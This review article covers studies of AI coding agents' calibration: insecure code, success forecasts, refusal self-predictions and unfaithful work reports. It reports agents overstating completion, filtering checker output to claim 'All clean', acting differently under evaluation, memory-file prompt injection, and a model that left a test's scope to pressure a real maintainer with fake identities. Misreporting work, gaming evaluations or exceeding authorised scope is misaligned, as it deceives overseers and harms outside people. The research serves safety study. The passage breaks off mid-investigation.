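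Newer agents don't necessarily write less secure code when the job is larger. Wu and colleagues had agents fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of a repository. The share of tasks with functional and secure code was at least about as high for the largest jobs as for the smallest, and GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on nearly a third of the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap leads agents to reproduce the original vulnerable version, while agents that design a whole module choose their own checks. They didn't ask the agents for confidence ratings, so calibration could still get worse as jobs get larger.

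### Repair, examples and filtering

A badly scaled rating might still help identify which code a model should revise. To test this, Siddiq and colleagues first corrected the ratings using results from half of the small tasks and counts of risky function calls in the code. For the other half, they sent every program with a corrected rating below 0.5 back to the model that had written it and asked the model to fix any vulnerabilities while keeping the program working. Each program could go through up to three rounds.

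| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs, before and after | 29.5%, 12.4% | 59.0%, 54.7% | 15.4%, 6.6% |
| Secure programs, before and after | 6.9%, 3.7% | 15.5%, 15.5% | 5.8%, 2.4% |
| Returned programs that became secure | 1.0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| ECE, before and after | 0.47, 0.57 | 0.20, 0.49 | 0.22, 0.74 |

Repair left two models with about half as many secure programs as before, mainly because it broke working code. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none of the programs returned to it secure, yet its ECE more than doubled. Its confidence in insecure code seems to have risen after the revision, as the share of such code rated 0.8 or more went from 61.8% to 82.9%. These percentages appear to cover insecure programs only, since GPT-4o-mini's starting figure (95.8%) is larger than the share of all its programs that were insecure.

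Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the corrected ratings identified risky code and that the obstacle was the models' inability to fix it. The results don't establish the first claim, because about 93% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure before repair, so a random selection would also have been mostly insecure.

The models never fixed a flaw that required replacing a dangerous function. Python's pickle, for example, loads stored objects and can run code an attacker has hidden in the file. The models kept the call and added superficial checks around it. When the researchers explicitly allowed them to switch to a safer format, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini 2.0 Flash 42%, but only 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's results and none of Gemini's were both secure and functional. Qwen3-Coder-Next removed fewer than 1% and broke every program that had worked.

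Showing the models two pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs removed 61% to 65% of the vulnerabilities. This rate overstates what the models learned, since a program that does nothing also has no vulnerabilities. The share of programs that were both secure and functional was 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 3.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.2% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. GPT-4o-mini failed mainly because of trivial differences in output, such as printing "Greetings!" without the line break that the test required, so its low score understates what it learned. When the examples included written reasoning, no model produced a program that was both secure and functional.

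Siddiq and colleagues consider filtering by functional tests the most effective remedy because it lowered the expected calibration error by 31% to 39%. Part of that drop occurs because, after filtering, the question put to the model matches the verdict used to score its answer. Filtering also makes the share of secure programs two to seven times as high as before. But it discards 46% to 86% of the output, and most of the programs that pass are still insecure.

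Disappointing results extend beyond these three models. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared 66 techniques for improving generated code on one newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. As a baseline, Kadam generated several programs and chose the best with an automated ranking. Only one technique clearly beat this baseline on the quality it was meant to improve, about as many as would be expected by chance. Security techniques reduced warnings from automated detectors far more often than they increased the share of code that was both functional and secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which agents' repairs passed the initial checks but missed their security goal. In 52 of them, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability.

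### How secure newer models' code is

GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and none of the three models that Siddiq and colleagues tested was among the strongest by late 2026. Newer models write safer code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models over three generations, giving each model 100 attempts at 119 short programming tasks. About 31% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts worked but were insecure, compared with 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the seven families' newest flagship models, at 28%.

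Progress has been uneven. Nearly every model still writes code that logs users' text without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. On a text-search task, the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treats the user's text as a regular expression, so an attacker can enter a search pattern that ties up the computer. Their predecessors avoided this by searching for the exact text. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the earlier GPT-5 mini on most of the weaknesses examined.

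A programming language's libraries can prevent some security mistakes. Among working programs that checked a signed login token, 73% of those written in Go were insecure, mostly because they failed to restrict which signing algorithm the token could use. In Python, where the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it will read a token, 4% were insecure. A model's record in one language may therefore be a poor guide to the security of its code in another.

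The rate of insecure code varies with the task, even for one model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that worked but was insecure in 13% of attempts at these short tasks, and on about 64% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues built from real vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and their agents wrote far more code per task. Kadam reports that frontier agents wrote functional but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real repositories. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) reports that the security company Veracode found that code from more than 100 models failed its security tests 44% of the time, with almost no improvement over the years. That average includes many weaker models, so frontier models may still have improved.

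Security reminders also seem to help newer models more. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested older models and found that an instruction to write secure code lowered the share of outputs with detected vulnerabilities only from 64.8% to 60.8%. When Wu and colleagues tested newer models, a one-sentence reminder raised the share of outputs that were both functional and secure by about 16 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

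An overconfidence gap depends on the success rate, so the gaps that Siddiq and colleagues measured can't be applied to newer models. GPT-4o-mini's average rating of 0.60 was far too high for its own code, but the same rating would be too low for a model whose programs were secure 80% of the time.

### Whether newer models notice their own flaws

Agents rarely volunteer that their code may be vulnerable. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory flaw had once occurred, and asked agents to write it again. When an agent reproduced the flaw, the researchers checked whether its final message mentioned the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

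The researchers then asked three of the agents to review the code they had just written for bugs. GPT-6 Astra now identified the specific flaw in 75.8% of its vulnerable programs, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. The agents often knew enough to recognise the flaw but hadn't used that knowledge while writing the code, or at least hadn't told the user.

When the researchers asked why they had written the code that way, the agents usually replied that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project, which contained the same kind of flaw. Sun and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, though explanations given afterwards might not be the real cause. They changed only whether the similar code was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. A security reminder raised these figures to 100% and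 68%.

An agent that can recognise a flaw on request may still be unable to tell safe code from unsafe code. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review only vulnerable programs, at most 60 per agent, so their results don't show how often the agents would wrongly flag secure ones. They did require the agent to name the exact flaw, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

Blain and Noiseux, the founders of the security company Cobalt AI, also tested models only on flawed code. They returned 89 flawed programs to the older models that had written them, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, but a model that flags everything would do the same. Whether the programs were flawed is also open to some dispute. A typical example was a C program that multiplies the number of items by four to calculate how much memory to reserve. In 32-bit arithmetic, which the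 company's tool assumed, a request for 1,073,741,825 items wraps round to 4 bytes. On a 64-bit computer, the same multiplication usually gives the right answer, so a model that reported no problem may have been assuming one.

An agent that talks about security may still write insecure code. *SecReason* (2026) found that 13.2% to 35.6% of reasoning models' working programs failed security tests on one benchmark, and that mentioning security in the reasoning did not reliably prevent these failures. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), researchers planted malicious instructions in a file that coding agents read for guidance. In one case, DeepSeek recognised the file as an attempt to make it write unsafe code and decided to ignore it. It then wrote insecure code, although it had written secure code for the same task without the file. The file may not have caused this failure,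 because its overall effect was small and inconsistent. But a user who read DeepSeek's comment about the file would probably have trusted the code more.

A review by a different model might catch more. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the best agent produced functional and secure code for 113 of 450 tasks, but at least one of the six agents did so on each of 198 tasks, so the agents failed on partly different tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's code, though they didn't test this, and no agent solved the other 252 tasks.

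None of these studies had the newer models state a probability that their code was secure. The nearest evidence comes from question answering. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that current models routinely state 90% to 100% confidence but are right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more.

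## Agents forecasting whether they will complete a task

Fixing a fault in a large software project can take an agent dozens of steps, such as reading files, editing them and running tests. The agent can state how confident it is that the whole task will succeed. Developers could use a forecast made beforehand to decide whether to assign the task, one made partway through to decide whether to stop the agent, and one made at the end to decide whether to accept the result.

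Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 before, during and after each attempt at a task. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second copy of the model, which hadn't done the work, estimated the probability of success. This copy could never run the code, and before the attempt it could only read the project's files. During the attempt it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch.

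| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After half | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it with orders to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

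Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap between its review forecast (77%) and its success rate (22%), at 55 percentage points. The gap was 38 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 34 for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%.

The agents' confidence fell as they worked, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline is weak evidence of growing realism. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on successful tasks, by 46 points compared with 38. Its average forecast then rose from 17% near the end of the work to 61% for the finished patch, possibly because reviewers saw the patch but not the steps that led to it.

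### Early forecasts and later reviews

For all three models, forecasts made beforehand from the task alone separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had also seen the patch.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
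| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The evidence for this advantage is weak. With 100 tasks and only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For Claude's AUROC, they run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 in review. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference is in the same direction for all three models, but three independent comparisons would agree in direction a quarter of the time even if timing made no difference.

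A plausible patch may draw the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. Before work began on adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was not knowing the exact name that the underlying browser engine required. The reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic seemed sound and raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

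A forecast may also separate successes from failures because it reflects how hard the task is, rather than how a particular attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured the two separately in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model acting as an agent in text-based simulations. After training on the outcomes of its attempts, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. If larger models are similar, forecasts made before the work starts should be nearly as accurate as those made during the attempt.

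Hathidara also found that successful attempts tend to end sooner, so late steps mostly belong to failures. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86 in three simulated environments. When researchers pool forecasts from every step, an agent can therefore appear to know whether it will succeed even if its forecasts only track how long the attempt has run.

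A larger experiment gave more mixed results on whether forecasts improve as the agent works. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten models on 499 real programming tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The agent gave a forecast after each action, up to 70 per task, and another after submitting its solution. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off), the final forecasts were significantly better than the first ones at distinguishing tasks the model solved from tasks it failed. Forecasts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models improved on this measure at first, then became worse than they were at the start. These models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the others.

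The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, but in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell during the work. The two studies used different models and different forecasters. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself and let it run code. Early forecasts are therefore not generally better. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger. All ten models overestimated their success, and those that reasoned before answering were no better calibrated than the others.

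### Asking for bugs

Ordinary reviewers mostly noted what was good about a patch and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to search for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving a probability. One patch that failed was supposed to make the online catalogue Open Library return an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

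This instruction produced the lowest calibration error of any forecast made before or after the work, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Some forecasts made partway through the work had lower errors, down to 0.19 for both GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but only because average confidence had dropped towards the success rate. Their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.52, close to chance.

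Lower confidence also explains GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement under the bug-finding instruction. Its forecasts fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so searching for bugs did not help it identify the failures. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts to fit past results improved calibration much more, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. The other two models' forecasts fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 versus 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This would mean that the instruction helped them distinguish failures from successes, but neither difference is statistically significant.

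Even the bug-finding forecasts were less accurate than simply stating each model's success rate for every task. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Stating the success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Koriat and colleagues got a similar result with people. Listing objections lowered people's confidence but didn't clearly make it a better guide to which answers were wrong.

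Having a different model review the patches doesn't remove the overconfidence either. In a small test on 25 tasks, every combination of reviewer and patch author was overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%, so the models didn't consistently rate their own patches higher.

### Choosing tasks when failure is costly

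Overconfidence matters most when an agent can decline a task and failure costs something. Suppose a task pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. With a probability of success p, its expected value is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above 0.5. At Gemini 3 Pro's average review forecast of 77%, the task looks worth 0.77 − 0.23 = +$0.54. At its actual success rate of 22%, the task is worth 0.22 − 0.78 = −$0.56. An agent acting on the forecast would accept, and would lose more than half a dollar per task on average.

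Barkan and colleagues ran an experiment with these payoffs. They first asked models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, without attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at identifying the tasks they could solve. Overconfidence shrank steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

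The researchers then offered some of these tasks as contracts, in 512 sequences of nine. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had earned or lost a dollar. Half the contracts were tasks that all the original models had solved, and half were tasks that all of them had failed. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn $0.50 per contract. The researchers instructed models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

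Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or choices and roughly broke even. More capable models didn't always learn more, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected itself, and after eight contracts all of them still forecast an average success rate above 50%.

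Barkan and colleagues attribute the extra profit mainly to the models accepting fewer contracts, because the models barely improved at telling winning contracts from losing ones. But declining contracts at random would not have raised profits, since half of those declined would have been winners. The models must have used the ability they already had to tell the two apart, since a stricter threshold can pick out the winners even when every confidence rating is too high. This was probably easier than it would be in ordinary work, because the contracts excluded tasks that only some of the models could solve.

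The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts. Almost every decision fitted a rule of accepting when the stated probability was above some threshold, and the thresholds implied caution about losses. The poor results came from the inflated probabilities. But this is a modest kind of rationality, because the answer format required models to state the probability immediately before deciding, and the researchers inferred each threshold from the choices afterwards. When Kumaran's team gave models a threshold in the instructions, the models followed it poorly.

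### Web pages and running code

Xuan and colleagues found the contrast between web search and running code in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They gave it factual questions with and without a search tool, and mathematics problems with and without a tool for running Python code. To keep the comparison fair, they looked at questions the model got wrong in every condition. The table gives its average confidence in those wrong answers.

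| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. A search nearly always returns text about the right subject, whether or not it contains the answer, and nothing in the results shows that the model has drawn the wrong conclusion. Irrelevant details raised clinicians' confidence in a similar way. A faulty program, by contrast, may crash or print an impossible number. Code therefore comes much closer than web pages to providing the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein set as a condition for human expertise.

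The model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. With code, too, the model averaged at least 87% confidence in its wrong answers. But calibration also depends on accuracy. On Natural Questions, training with search raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%, so the model's overall overconfidence probably fell even as it became more confident in its wrong answers.

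The usefulness of feedback from running code also depends on what the check tests. A program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong problem. The agents that Barkan and colleagues tested could run code throughout their work and remained overconfident.

### Reports of finished work

Coding agents rarely give developers a probability of success. They usually finish with a report of what they did, which may be all that a developer reads before accepting the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real conversations with the records of what the agents had done. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted or did not support it, whether or not the agent could have known better. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and their other published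 figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

The researchers studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. Only 6% misreported the result of a test or other check. Users may miss some kinds of false claim more often than others, but agents seem to falsely report that tests passed much less often than they draw conclusions that real results don't support.

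One agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting approval. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested that it started, which took 19 milliseconds. The test used a stand-in for the plugin's host program, and the real program still hung when the user tried it. A third agent filtered a code checker's output to show only the number of files checked, then announced "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

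Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

Agents' admissions of failure appear more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, counted a final report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run, though an earlier version may well have worked. These numbers are small, but they suggest that developers should focus their checks on reports of success.

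Fault-finding prompts work better when a model can compare a report with a record. Checking whether an agent ran a test is easier than judging whether its code will work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the full records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers had it check for the kinds of error they had catalogued, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. They built the catalogue from the same collection of conversations, so it may work less well elsewhere.

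### Whether newer models misreport less

Developers' own tests suggest that false reports are becoming less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task required a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. OpenAI warns that such tests don't show how often models misreport their work in ordinary use, so the ratios are more useful than the rates.

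OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged minor misconduct, such as overstated confidence or success, in 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, where GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal misconduct, according to the system card. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the monitor missing more of GPT-6 Astra's misconduct.

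Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In one test from the company's June system card, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But Mythos 5.1 is also more willing to state things it knows to be false when instructed to and the harm seems low, so a model that is more honest about finished work may not be more honest in other ways.

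Evidence from real use is less encouraging. Tang and colleagues, as cited by Yang and colleagues, found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised with coding agents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the companies' results, because the share would also grow if agents' other faults declined faster than inaccurate self-reports did.

If models recognise that they are being tested, the companies' figures could look better than the models' ordinary behaviour would justify. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's search inside its models for signs that they treated a situation as a test and let that influence a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes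 the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Yang and colleagues' 37% figure comes from real work, so it largely avoids this problem, but a single figure can't show whether newer agents are more accurate.

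## What models say they would do, and what they do

When a model says "I would refuse to help with that", a developer has no record yet to check the claim against, as they would if a coding agent reported that its work was finished. Gondil tested such predictions for the simplest kind of behavior, a single reply to a single request.

### Predicting a refusal

The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests covered five levels of harm, from educational questions (level 1) through borderline requests (level 3) to clearly harmful instructions from an existing test collection (level 5). Each request came in three wordings. For each wording, the model predicted whether it would refuse, then rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. Most models made 900 predictions. The model then received the same request in a fresh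 conversation, and an automated classifier judged whether it had refused.

The table shows how often the predictions were right, grouped by how the model responded to different wordings of a request. Newer models have overtaken all four.

| Requests the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently answered | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
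| Usually answered | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Usually refused | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Consistently refused | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, which are harder to predict. Each request had three wordings, and the model typically refused one or two of them. Always predicting the model's usual response to each request would therefore be right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that and the two Claude models did better, so the Claude models could partly predict which wordings would change their response.

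Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But three attempts per request can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found such requests. Measuring how common they are would take more attempts.

The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT-5.2 often declined one part of a request and helped with another, and Gondil counted these partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. The yes-or-no question the models answered didn't define refusal, which may explain some of GPT-5.2's apparent errors under the stricter definition.

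### Sensitivity and bias

A model can predict its refusals badly because it can't tell which requests it will refuse, or because it expects to refuse too often or too rarely. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these problems separately. Let H be the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal, and F the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted one. Then

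Sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Sensitivity is a form of discrimination, and higher values are better. A negative c means the model leans towards predicting refusal.

Sonnet 4's published scores correspond to an H of about 98.5% and an F of about 9.1%. Their z values, 2.18 and −1.33, give a sensitivity of 3.51 and a bias of −0.42. Llama's sensitivity was almost as high, at 3.29, but its bias was stronger, at −0.86. It was wrong about 31% of the requests it consistently answered and only 1% of those it consistently refused. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sensitivity, 2.40, but it was right more often than Llama because it had little bias (0.18).

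Overall sensitivity scores range from 2.4 to 3.5, higher than the scores among requests that a model treated consistently (1.5 to 2.8) or inconsistently (0.5 to 2.1). Part of each model's success therefore comes from telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which someone who knew nothing about the model could also do.

### Predicted refusals that did not happen

If a company asks a model whether it would help a user build a weapon and treats "I would refuse" as an assurance of safety, the dangerous error is for the model to predict a refusal and then comply. Sonnet 4 made this error 60 times and the opposite error, predicting compliance and then refusing, 3 times.

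The model was less likely to refuse than it predicted, a pattern Gondil calls conservative. That description fits if the predictions are used to filter requests, because the filter would block too many. But as a claim about its own behavior, the model was overconfident that it would refuse.

Sonnet 4 predicted its own behavior with 93.0% accuracy, but its predictions of refusal were much less reliable than its predictions of compliance. Its sensitivity and bias scores imply that it refused about 235 of the 900 requests and had predicted 232 of those refusals. It also predicted refusal for 60 requests that it complied with, so about one in five of its roughly 292 predicted refusals didn't happen. Only 3 of its roughly 608 predictions of compliance were wrong. GPT-5.2 made 45 of the dangerous errors, where a model predicts refusal but complies, and 55 of the opposite kind. The same calculation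 suggests that about 13% of its predicted refusals didn't happen.

Some of these errors were probably harmless. At least 26 of Sonnet 4's 60 errors involved level 3 requests, which are only borderline, so answering may have been reasonable. About as many involved level 4 requests, which Gondil labelled likely harmful.

### Comparison with a simple rule

The harm levels can be used to test how much the models' self-knowledge added. A simple rule based only on harm level would predict refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance at levels 1 to 3. Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. These rates appear to be Sonnet 4's, since they match its total of about 235 refusals if it refused everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2.

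On that assumption, the rule would be wrong about one of the 300 borderline requests and about 65 of the 150 likely harmful ones. Its accuracy would be about 93%, the same as Sonnet 4's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour.

But the model and the rule made different mistakes. At level 4, where Sonnet 4 refused some requests and answered others, its predictions were wrong 20.7% of the time, while the rule would have been wrong 43% of the time. Its predictions therefore contained information about its behavior that the harm level didn't. At level 3, it was wrong 9.0% of the time, because it predicted that it would refuse requests it almost always answered. Using the model's predictions at level 4 and the rule at every other level would have roughly halved the model's errors, although a combination chosen after seeing the results might do less well on new requests.

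Sonnet 4.5 made only about 39 errors, so if its refusals followed a similar pattern, it probably beat the rule. Even that wouldn't show that the model was introspecting, because another model might predict the same refusals from the text of the request.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Gondil proposes routing the model's predictions by their confidence ratings, so that a system acts on the confident ones and sends the others to a human reviewer. The last row of the table follows from the other published figures.

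| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions with top confidence | 65.2% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Right at top confidence | 96.4% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 76.3% |
| Right at lower confidence | 87% | 80% | 83% | 94% |

Routing would help most with Sonnet 4.5. Out of 10,000 requests like Gondil's, the model would give top confidence to 8,540 predictions, about 145 of them wrong. Reviewers would receive the other 1,460, about 285 of them wrong, so they could catch up to two thirds of all the errors.

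Whether 145 confident errors are acceptable depends on how many of them were cases where the model predicted it would refuse and then didn't, and Gondil didn't publish that number. It also depends on the mix of requests. A third of Gondil's requests were likely or clearly harmful, but most people's requests are ordinary, so a company couldn't assume the same error rate for its own users.

Routing Llama's less confident predictions to reviewers would be counterproductive, because those predictions were right about 94% of the time, more often than the ones the system would act on without review. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were only slightly informative, since 80% of its errors had the highest rating.

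### An attack on a real software project

A model can refuse a request in one reply, but an agent makes many decisions over hours of work, and it may not have been asked in advance about the one that matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, encountered this problem in July 2026 while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data.

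UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of this challenge. In ten of them, an agent left the simulation's intended scope and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

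In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the agent's scope. But Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in some runs where it had everything it needed.

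During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them. If it had good reason to think so, the attack was mainly a mistake about the facts. The institute's researchers therefore tried to find out whether better information would have stopped the attack.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so their software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers generated a summary for this moment and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was not an authorised target or that the attack would affect real people.

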